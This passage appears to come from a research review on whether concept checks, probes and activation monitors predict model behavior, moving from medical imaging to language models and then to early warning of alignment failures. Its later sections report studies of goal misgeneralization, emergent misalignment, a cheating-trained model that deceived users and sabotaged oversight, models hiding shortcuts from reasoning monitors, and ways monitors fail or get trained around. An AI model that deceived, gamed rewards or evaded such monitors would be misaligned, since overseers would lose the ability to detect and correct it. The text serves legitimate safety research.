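Even when the list of concepts is complete, disagreement among experts about which concepts are present limits how closely a model can agree with them. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic assessment of knee osteoarthritis severity in portable devices* that surgeons vary in how they apply the standard knee grade. The review *Artificial intelligence in diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis and prediction of arthroplasty outcomes* reports that one network averaged 67% accuracy on this grade, and describes its agreement as comparable to that between surgeons.

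Suppose each radiologist judges a yes-or-no finding correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Two radiologists then agree on 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect detector agrees with each of them on 90%. A detector that agrees with one radiologist on 95% of images must have learned some of that radiologist's mistakes.

Random mistakes in the labels also make detectors look more alike. Two detectors that are really right 95% and 85% of the time would score 86% and 78% against this radiologist's labels, assuming their errors are independent too. The better detector still scores higher, but researchers need more images to be sure of the difference. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the radiologist always overlooks small spurs, a detector that also overlooks them can outscore one that finds them. This is a concern for the knee CBMs because most of their concept labels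 come from a single reader.

Labels from a vision-language model add another limit. If they match the experts' labels on 80% of images, a detector that matched the experts perfectly would score only 80% against the model's labels. A detector that scores 95% against the model's labels matches the experts on between 75% and 85% of images, depending on how the errors overlap. A developer therefore needs some expert labels to interpret the score.

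Expert knowledge can still help when the data are noisy. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) compared two versions of a CBM with the same concept detector. In one, a radiologist specified which diseases can cause which findings, and in the other, the model learned these links from data. The radiologist's version had an AUC of 0.797 and the learned version 0.763. Some of the learned links were implausible, such as one from a collapsed lung to an "unremarkable" X-ray.

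This is evidence that expert constraints can raise in-distribution accuracy, but Rafferty and colleagues didn't test either version at another hospital. They also extracted the findings and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports, so the test may favor a model that links them as radiologists do.

### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

A model will agree less with experts if it relies on a new sign of disease, but also if it relies on a scanner mark. Pierson and colleagues' attribution map showed that the pain network relied mostly on the knee joint, but the network could still have used a shortcut there. *Mask of Truth* reports the same limitation for photographs of the eye.

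Data from other institutions provide a better test, because a sign of disease should still predict the outcome there and a shortcut often won't. The review *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* calls independent validation at several centers the minimum standard. Several sites are much more informative than one, because a shortcut with a 50% chance of holding at each new hospital, independently of the others, would hold at all of five hospitals only 3% of the time. Hospitals that share equipment or a study protocol aren't independent, so the breast cancer features have passed a harder test than the pain network.

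The outcome in the new data also has to be independent of the experts' judgment. If Pierson and colleagues had tested their network against radiologists' grades at another hospital, anything it had discovered would have counted as an error there too. They instead used patients' reports of pain, and Beck and colleagues used survival.

Until a developer has such data, low agreement is a reason to test the model elsewhere, but not enough reason to reject it.

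## Do the internal concepts of language models predict their behavior on unfamiliar inputs?

Radiologists have an agreed list of signs for grading arthritis, but nobody has such a list for working out which country a city is in or whether a program contains a bug. Researchers who study language models therefore look for concepts inside the model. A few have tested whether those concepts predict what the model will do with a new kind of input. Some predict which of a single model's answers are right. Others take many models with equal in-distribution accuracy and predict which rule each will follow, which is closer to the choice a developer faces before deployment.

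### Checking whether a model used its usual method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, gave five tasks to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters:

- decide whether a price lies between two amounts
- pick out the one of two people whose name a sentence doesn't repeat
- name the country that a city is in
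- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- obey an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from

The analysis of each task began with an intermediate step that earlier research had found in language models. In the names task, this step is working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. The model then looks up the name in that position.

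To find the position inside the model, they used a method called distributed alignment search, which copies part of the activations from one run of the model into another. If h₁ is the activations for one sentence, h₂ is the activations for another, and P picks out the part to copy, the first run continues from

h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁).

Training adjusts P until the copy has the right effect. If the answer to the second sentence is the second name in that sentence, the first run should now give the second name in the first sentence, not the name from the second sentence. If a part of the activations passes this test, it helps cause the answer.

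The researchers then used these variables to predict whether the model's answer to a new question was right. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from the new run into runs on familiar questions that the model answered correctly. Suppose the model's new answer was the second name. If 18 of 20 familiar runs now give their second name, the new answer scores 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, which makes a mistake more likely. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question, but it could miss a mistake if the model worked out the wrong position and then used it consistently.

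Value probing takes less computation because it copies nothing. A linear classifier learns to predict the variable's value from the same part of the activations, using only questions that the model answered correctly. The classifier's confidence is the score, so a 98% probability of "second" suggests that the model's answer is right, while 55% suggests that it is doubtful.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two standard ones, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. A correctness probe is a linear probe trained on familiar questions to separate right answers from wrong ones.

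### Do causes predict better than correlates?

The researchers changed the questions in ten ways that left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Writing the names in Chinese, for example, lowered it from 98% to 83%. Each method then scored equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and its AUC measures how well it ranked the right ones above the wrong ones. The table gives six of the ten shifts, with the best of four versions of the confidence score for each:

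| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last word | Probe on causal variable | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Cities, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cities, unusual examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
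| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. But it differs from the other methods in both how it works and which information it uses, so comparing the two columns of probes is a fairer test of whether causes predict better than correlates. Both columns contain ordinary correctness probes. One set is trained on activations at the end of the prompt, and the other on activations where the causal variable is located. For exam questions and Harry Potter, these locations are the same, so the scores are equal. On the six shifts in the other three tasks, the causal probes had an average AUC of 0.81 and the last-word probes 0.70.

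Testing on familiar questions would not have revealed this difference for prices and cities, because the two probes had the same AUC there (0.955 for prices and 0.895 for cities). After the four shifts in those tasks, the causal probe scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher. Probes on background information, which plays no part in the assumed method, averaged only 0.68 across all ten shifts.

Simulation's advantage over confidence scores was larger when the shift was more severe. In one version of the cities task, the prompt contained two worked examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

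Some variables in the model's early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake. For instance, a model might always identify the city but sometimes recall the wrong country. Value probing was weaker than simulation, with an average AUC of about 0.75 across the ten shifts.

Simulation also requires researchers to know something about the model's method. Huang and colleagues knew only that the model chooses the position of an option when it answers exam questions in subjects from algebra to law. On familiar exam questions, simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 versus 0.810).

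### Computer code and olympiad problems

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the same methods to two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model judged whether a program was correct, and the researchers tried to predict when its judgment was right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on programs in another, such as Java.

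For Qwen3-Coder, a value probe on the causal variable had an AUC 0.09 higher than confidence after the change of language. It also beat the best method that used no causal information by an average of 0.04. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others. None of the predictors of a model's judgment transferred reliably between a benchmark of algorithm puzzles and one of practical programming tasks.

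Campos and colleagues traced the gain for Qwen3-Coder to the part of the activations that the search had found, not to the copying. In Huang and colleagues' results, by contrast, simulation usually beat value probing. The Qwen3-Coder result suggests that interventions help find the right variable, but once it is found, reading it is sometimes enough.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, asking entrants to predict which of a model's correct answers to olympiad problems are robust. The organizers write each problem as a template so they can change the numbers, such as the lengths of a triangle's sides, and see whether the model still solves it. They tried two baseline methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A linear probe on the activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier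 based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69%. The margins of error are wide (about 8 and 10 points), and neither method looks for causal variables, but the result still shows that a probe on a model's internals can do worse than a measure of its confidence.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compared many models instead of many answers. They trained 270 small language models to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

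- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- Under the nesting rule, the closing parentheses must also never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

The training data contained only strings on which the counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses) and the nesting rule (each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one, with none left open) agree. For example, "(())" is valid under both rules and "(()" is invalid under both. The rules disagree on "))((", which is valid only under the counting rule. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so this accuracy couldn't show which rule a model had learned. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time.

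Li and colleagues tried to predict this from attention patterns on familiar strings. A language model contains many attention heads, components that give each earlier symbol a weight. They looked for heads whose weights distinguished the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other places. A model with such a head must have computed something close to the nesting rule. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings, and 68% of all the models that did so had such a head.

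Li and colleagues then tested predictions on models they had held out. They compared the nesting heads with 15 simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and with three training settings that a developer would already know. The table gives the AUC for predicting which models follow the nesting rule:

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
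| Nesting heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best guide when the predictor's data included models with the same settings. For models with new settings, the training settings were little better than guessing, but the attention patterns remained useful. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a model's internals predict its generalization better than other information available in advance.

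To test whether the heads caused the behavior, Li and colleagues made every head give equal weight to all the symbols. For one type of nesting head, this made models follow the nesting rule less. For another type, it made them follow the rule more, so those heads were associated with the rule but interfered with it. These results are for heads classified by their behavior on the new strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads on familiar strings, as a developer making a forecast would have to, equalizing the weights tended to make models follow the rule less for both types.

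A second task gives clearer evidence that an attention pattern can predict which rule a model follows without causing the model to follow it. In this task, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces the grammatical question "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training sentences fit both rules, and the models differed almost only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary. Their reported figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the grammatical rule on new sentences, as did about 8 of the 20 without one. Yet removing the pattern changed the models' behavior by less than one percentage point on average.

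These models have only 53,000 to 19 million parameters, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for. A company that has trained one large model also can't train hundreds of copies to learn which patterns go with which behavior.

### Do readable features make better detectors?

Researchers can also find concepts without choosing them first, by training a sparse autoencoder and then describing its features, for example as "mentions of living rooms". If readable features are more stable than other information, a classifier built from a few of them should work better on new data than a linear probe, which can use every pattern in the activations.

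Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features on 113 tasks using Gemma-2-9B. With plenty of clean data, these classifiers beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. On average, they did no better than the standard methods when the researchers reduced the training data, unbalanced the classes or flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, they often did worse than linear probes.

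The "living room" feature shows how a readable feature can fail. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English sentences (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, written by a language model, named a concept, but the feature mostly detected the English words for that concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried discarding features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant. For each of three tasks, they had another language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top ones. On two tasks, going from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the third task needed all eight. Most of the failures therefore came from relevant features that stopped working.

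In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results on a safety task. They trained probes to detect whether a user's request was harmful, then tested them on requests from new sources and on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

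Part of the problem was that the original autoencoder lost information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from its features. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than ordinary ones on familiar test requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that features for spurious patterns may be as easy to pick up as features for real ones.

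The readable features did help to clean the data. One feature separated harmful from harmless requests by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before comparing the probes. The linear probe's near-perfect score therefore benefited from cleaning that the readable features had made easier, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own data using ordinary probes.

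Marks, who led the earlier work on removing gender features from a classifier, argues that even perfect sparse autoencoder features might not have beaten a linear probe in these experiments, because they really test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If he is right, the results are evidence less against sparse autoencoders than against the idea that relying on recognizable concepts makes a classifier robust. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features to keep or reject. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most evaluations used clean labels and little distribution shift. That criticism applies less to these two studies, which tested noisy labels, translations and new jailbreaks.

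*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can detect small changes in prompts that lower a language model's performance. Their features might therefore help identify unfamiliar inputs even if they make poor classifiers. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, so a probe that scores nearly perfectly on new jailbreaks may not do as well under every kind of distribution shift.

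A good detector also doesn't necessarily predict what the model will do. In the DeepMind experiment, a request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked, so the probe's score doesn't measure how well it predicts refusals. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports an extreme example in which a probe could read the right answer to yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from the model's activations about 97% of the time, but the model answered correctly only about half the time.

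### Is it readability or causal role that matters?

Huang and colleagues' experiment alone can't separate the effect of a variable's causal role from that of its readability, because their causal variables are also easy to describe. Anyone would recognize the concept "Is the price above the lower limit?", while the background information has no such name. The other experiments help to separate the two. The "living room" feature was readable but unreliable. In Li and colleagues' parentheses task, simple attention statistics predicted behavior about as well as the nesting heads, although the statistics aren't defined in terms of nesting. Readability itself therefore seems to add little predictive power.

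The evidence that causal role helps prediction is stronger but mixed. Causal role helped on most of Huang and colleagues' shifts and with one of the two code models. It isn't always necessary, since the heads in the question task predicted a rule that didn't depend on them. Heads like these reflect what the model has learned, but researchers have to study many similar models to discover what they indicate. Causal variables are more practical because researchers can find and test them within a single model.

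Causal tests on familiar data can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention weights in their parentheses models, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the effect on familiar strings was weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new ones. A component that seems unimportant before deployment may matter a lot afterward, perhaps because other components can replace it only on familiar inputs.

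Readable descriptions still help researchers decide what to test. Huang and colleagues had to name a variable before they could search for it. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds that the features most selective for a concept often don't have the largest effect on the output, so choosing the feature that best matches a concept can mean choosing the wrong one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a translation model whose errors fit two explanations, one based on gender and the other on profession. Both held up when researchers repeated the analysis, and researchers could tell which was right only by testing their different predictions on new data.

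## Can concept disagreement give early warning of alignment failures?

An alignment failure happens when an AI system competently pursues something its developers or users did not intend. This could arise much as shortcuts do in medical models. The system learns a stand-in for the intended goal that works as well in training, and the two lead to different behavior only after deployment. Checking the system's concepts before deployment might expose the stand-in.

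### A game agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

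They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. To separate it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is following a routine without a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and

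p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. Incompetent systems cause accidents, but a competent system with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The agent's score could mislead a tester, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which sounds like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The problem is easy to fix once someone knows what the stand-in is. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last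 20% of the level could collect them wherever they were.

Inspecting the agent would have partly helped. One part of its network, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent will earn from its current position. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the coin's presence made no discernible difference. But the estimates peaked at the wall that closes the level, and when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials. An auditor who relied on the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't matter, but would have mispredicted what the agent would do instead.

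### Why honesty is harder to check than a coin

Honesty lacks the agreed labels that we have for coins, which everyone recognizes, or bone spurs, on which radiologists mostly agree. People would differ over whether an assistant is dishonest if it leaves out an unwelcome fact or repeats a common mistake in good faith. Researchers often avoid the need for agreed labels by contrasting instructions. They record a model's activations when they instruct it to be honest and when they instruct it to deceive, and they treat the difference as the model's concept of honesty. That difference could also reflect tone, or the model's readiness to play a character.

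Finding a concept of honesty in a system would not show that the system is honest, because it can represent honesty without acting on it. A system that deceives people needs some representation of what is true and what they believe, so a probe for honesty might work especially well on a system that is good at deception.

A language model may also detect signs that a prompt comes from a test and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a pneumonia network doesn't change its behavior when audited. The success rates of medical audits are therefore a poor guide to how well an audit of such a language model would work.

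### Do capable systems share people's concepts?

The problem of labels may be easier to solve if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, many different learners, including people and AI systems, end up with similar concepts because of how the world is structured. A capable system would then have a concept of honesty close to ours, and researchers would only have to locate it.

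Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the best case for this. They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. Wentworth and Lorell then prove when one learner's concept is certain to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, A and B. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

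- Mediation: given A, the first observation provides no further information about the second, so P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out A, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in either part gives the same reading, and the parts have nothing else in common. If Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, Alice's must be a function of it, because Bob's variable has to capture everything the two observations share, and that includes Alice's variable. The theorem holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

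Honesty may not meet the redundancy condition. A single true answer doesn't reveal whether a speaker is honest, because liars tell the truth much of the time, though a thousand answers might. But if a system is truthful when it detects a test and deceptive when it doesn't, its answers in tests don't determine how honest its other answers are. The condition then fails in the case that matters most for safety.

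Another objection is that natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Their theorem also assumes that both learners divide the world into the same observations, and a different division can change which information is redundant. Finally, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, which may be of little practical use, just as an encrypted file contains the same information as the original but nobody can read it without the key.

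The evidence from neural networks is weaker than it first seemed. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above that baseline. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items are close neighbors, though not on how far apart they are. *What Converges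 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the meaning of this contrast remains unclear, because the two kinds of score differ in more than scale. The networks also learned from text and photographs that people made, which alone might explain why they agree with each other and with people.

### The arithmetic of a warning

Developers can't tell from theory alone whether a concept check would work, so they need to know its error rates. A usable check has to flag most failures before they happen, raise few false alarms, and keep working when developers train models against it.

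Because most models are fine, even a monitor that rarely flags good models can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a company saves 1,000 checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training), of which 20 are bad. A monitor catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. That is still seven times the 2% rate of bad checkpoints overall, and testing 114 checkpoints closely takes much less work than testing 1,000. But the monitor misses four bad checkpoints. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of the good checkpoints.

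### "Persona" features in GPT-4o

The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The chat model described earlier that learned from bad medical advice is an example. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features and compared them before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers.

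The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona," activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them, so the feature influences the behavior. It shows that an unwanted concept has appeared rather than that an expected one is missing. Similarly, in the hand X-ray experiments, testing for the hospital tag revealed the faulty networks, but testing for clinical concepts did not.

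The change in this feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the types of training data that Wang and colleagues compared. But they had chosen the feature because it rose in misaligned models, which partly explains this success. Medical audits of models already known to fail had a similar limitation.

To see how early the signal appears, they fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models' misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The signal was therefore early in the amount of bad data, not in time. Nothing indicates that a model trained on 5% bad data would later have turned malicious, so the alarm was correct if the developer wants to find contaminated training data, but may have been false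 if the developer wants to predict malicious behavior.

Another model, which Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding problems, provides better evidence that the signal can reveal something new. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before the training, and in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. The researchers propose using such features in an "early warning system". They note that their own case was easy because they already knew what the bad behavior was, a few standard questions could bring it out, and the fine-tuning was brief.

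### Following a model during training

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as "evil". Researchers find it by comparing activations when the model shows the trait with activations when it doesn't. Movement along the vector during fine-tuning can be a sign that the model's character is changing.

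Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared a monitor of this kind with one that uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and asked the model 30 questions under each prompt. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two sets of prompts, the trait's direction is

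d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

At each checkpoint, they measured how far the model's average activations on neutral questions had moved along each of the seven directions since the start. They trained a second, much simpler model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

The researchers set up the monitors with four fine-tuning datasets and tested them on three others, using four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The last column below applies each monitor's error rates to the earlier example, in which only 2% of checkpoints are bad:

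| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | Alarms that would be right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 50% |
| An "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 44% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 6% |

The seven-trait monitor was very accurate, but it rarely gave early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavior changed, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterward. Its five false alarms all came from runs that later became dangerous, so they might count as early warnings.

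Choosing relevant traits helped. When Nghiem and colleagues used seven unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. This is some of the best evidence that concepts people care about carry information about alignment failures. The name given to each direction is a less reliable guide to what it measures. The directions overlap, the traits that matter most differ from model to model, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating any single direction as a measure of its named trait. A drop along the "honesty" direction therefore doesn't show that a model has become less honest.

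The monitor also depends on data from similar failures. It missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger model, Qwen 14B. After the researchers set it up again with that model's own data, it missed 16.4%. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers withheld the datasets of harmful advice, but 68% when they withheld the one other dataset that had made all four models dangerous.

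Other work is divided on how stable such signals are. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that activations from a few attention heads in one misaligned model can partly stand in for those in another, which would help a monitor built for one fine-tuned model work on another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that changes in the weights and gradients during fine-tuning don't reliably coincide with changes in behavior. It also argues that emergent misalignment is brittle and partly reflects quirks of the data, such as response length.

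For this kind of failure, testing the model's behavior directly may work just as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps while they learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could have stopped training in time without examining the model's internals. A concept monitor takes less compute to run at every checkpoint, but it would be more valuable for failures that test questions don't reveal. Researchers have the least evidence about those failures.

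### Checking one prediction at a time

A warning can also apply to a single answer instead of a whole model. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, automated this for image classifiers. They defined one concept for each pair of classes, meaning whatever those two classes share and the others lack. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this gives 45 concepts, nine for each class. An extra layer learns to detect them in the network's activations. If the network answers "cat", the nine cat concepts should be present and the other 36 absent, and the answer passes if

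(number of concepts that fit the answer) / (total number of concepts) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the user sets.

On CIFAR-10, 91% of the network's answers passed the check, and 93% of those were right, compared with 48% of the answers that failed. The check therefore flagged about 42% of the network's mistakes and 5% of its correct answers. However, the network's own confidence, after a standard correction, separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The concepts also needn't mean anything to a person. For example, it's unclear what dogs and airplanes share that other classes lack. The method tests whether a network's answer is consistent with the rest of its activations, not whether it agrees with people.

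The check did better than confidence against attacks. When Nanda and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to change the network's answer, at least 98% of the images altered by three kinds of attack failed the check, as did 41% of those altered by a fourth. Attackers who also targeted the concepts could still pass the check, but they had to change the images about 17 times as much, and people noticed those changes 85% of the time. However, the attackers could change only the images, while developers who train against a signal change the model itself.

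### What happens when developers train against the signal

Suppose developers penalize a model whenever its toxic persona feature is active. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less malicious, or by producing the same behavior through activations that the feature doesn't capture. The monitor would look equally reassuring in both cases. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop doesn't show that it took fewer. This evidence is about written reasoning, and internal concepts might be harder or easier to hide.

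The closest evidence on internal concepts comes from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. Misaligned answers returned even though the researchers had blocked updates along a direction linked to them. They did not penalize a monitor's score, but the result suggests that training can produce the same behavior in another way.

Developers can make a warning signal less reliable even if they never train on it directly. Suppose a training recipe always produces a bad model, and a monitor misses 20% of bad models. A developer who reruns the recipe with small changes until no alarm sounds has an 89% chance of getting a bad model past the monitor within ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Developers should therefore look for the cause of an alarm rather than just try again.

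### A prompt for closer testing, not a certificate

An alarm from one of these monitors is worth acting on now. At the seven-trait monitor's error rates, a developer screening 1,000 checkpoints, 20 of them bad, would get about 39 alarms, half of them for bad checkpoints. Running thorough behavioral tests on the flagged checkpoints is a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a bad model.

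The absence of a flag is much harder to interpret. At the same error rates, only about one in 2,700 unflagged checkpoints would be bad, which seems low enough to certify a model as safe. But for a model like Qwen 14B before the monitor was recalibrated, the monitor would miss every bad checkpoint, and the risk for an unflagged checkpoint would still be about one in 50. A developer facing an unfamiliar kind of failure can't tell which of these figures applies. Nghiem and colleagues explicitly say that their guarantees don't cover hidden backdoors or models that behave differently under evaluation, the failures for which a safety certificate would matter most.
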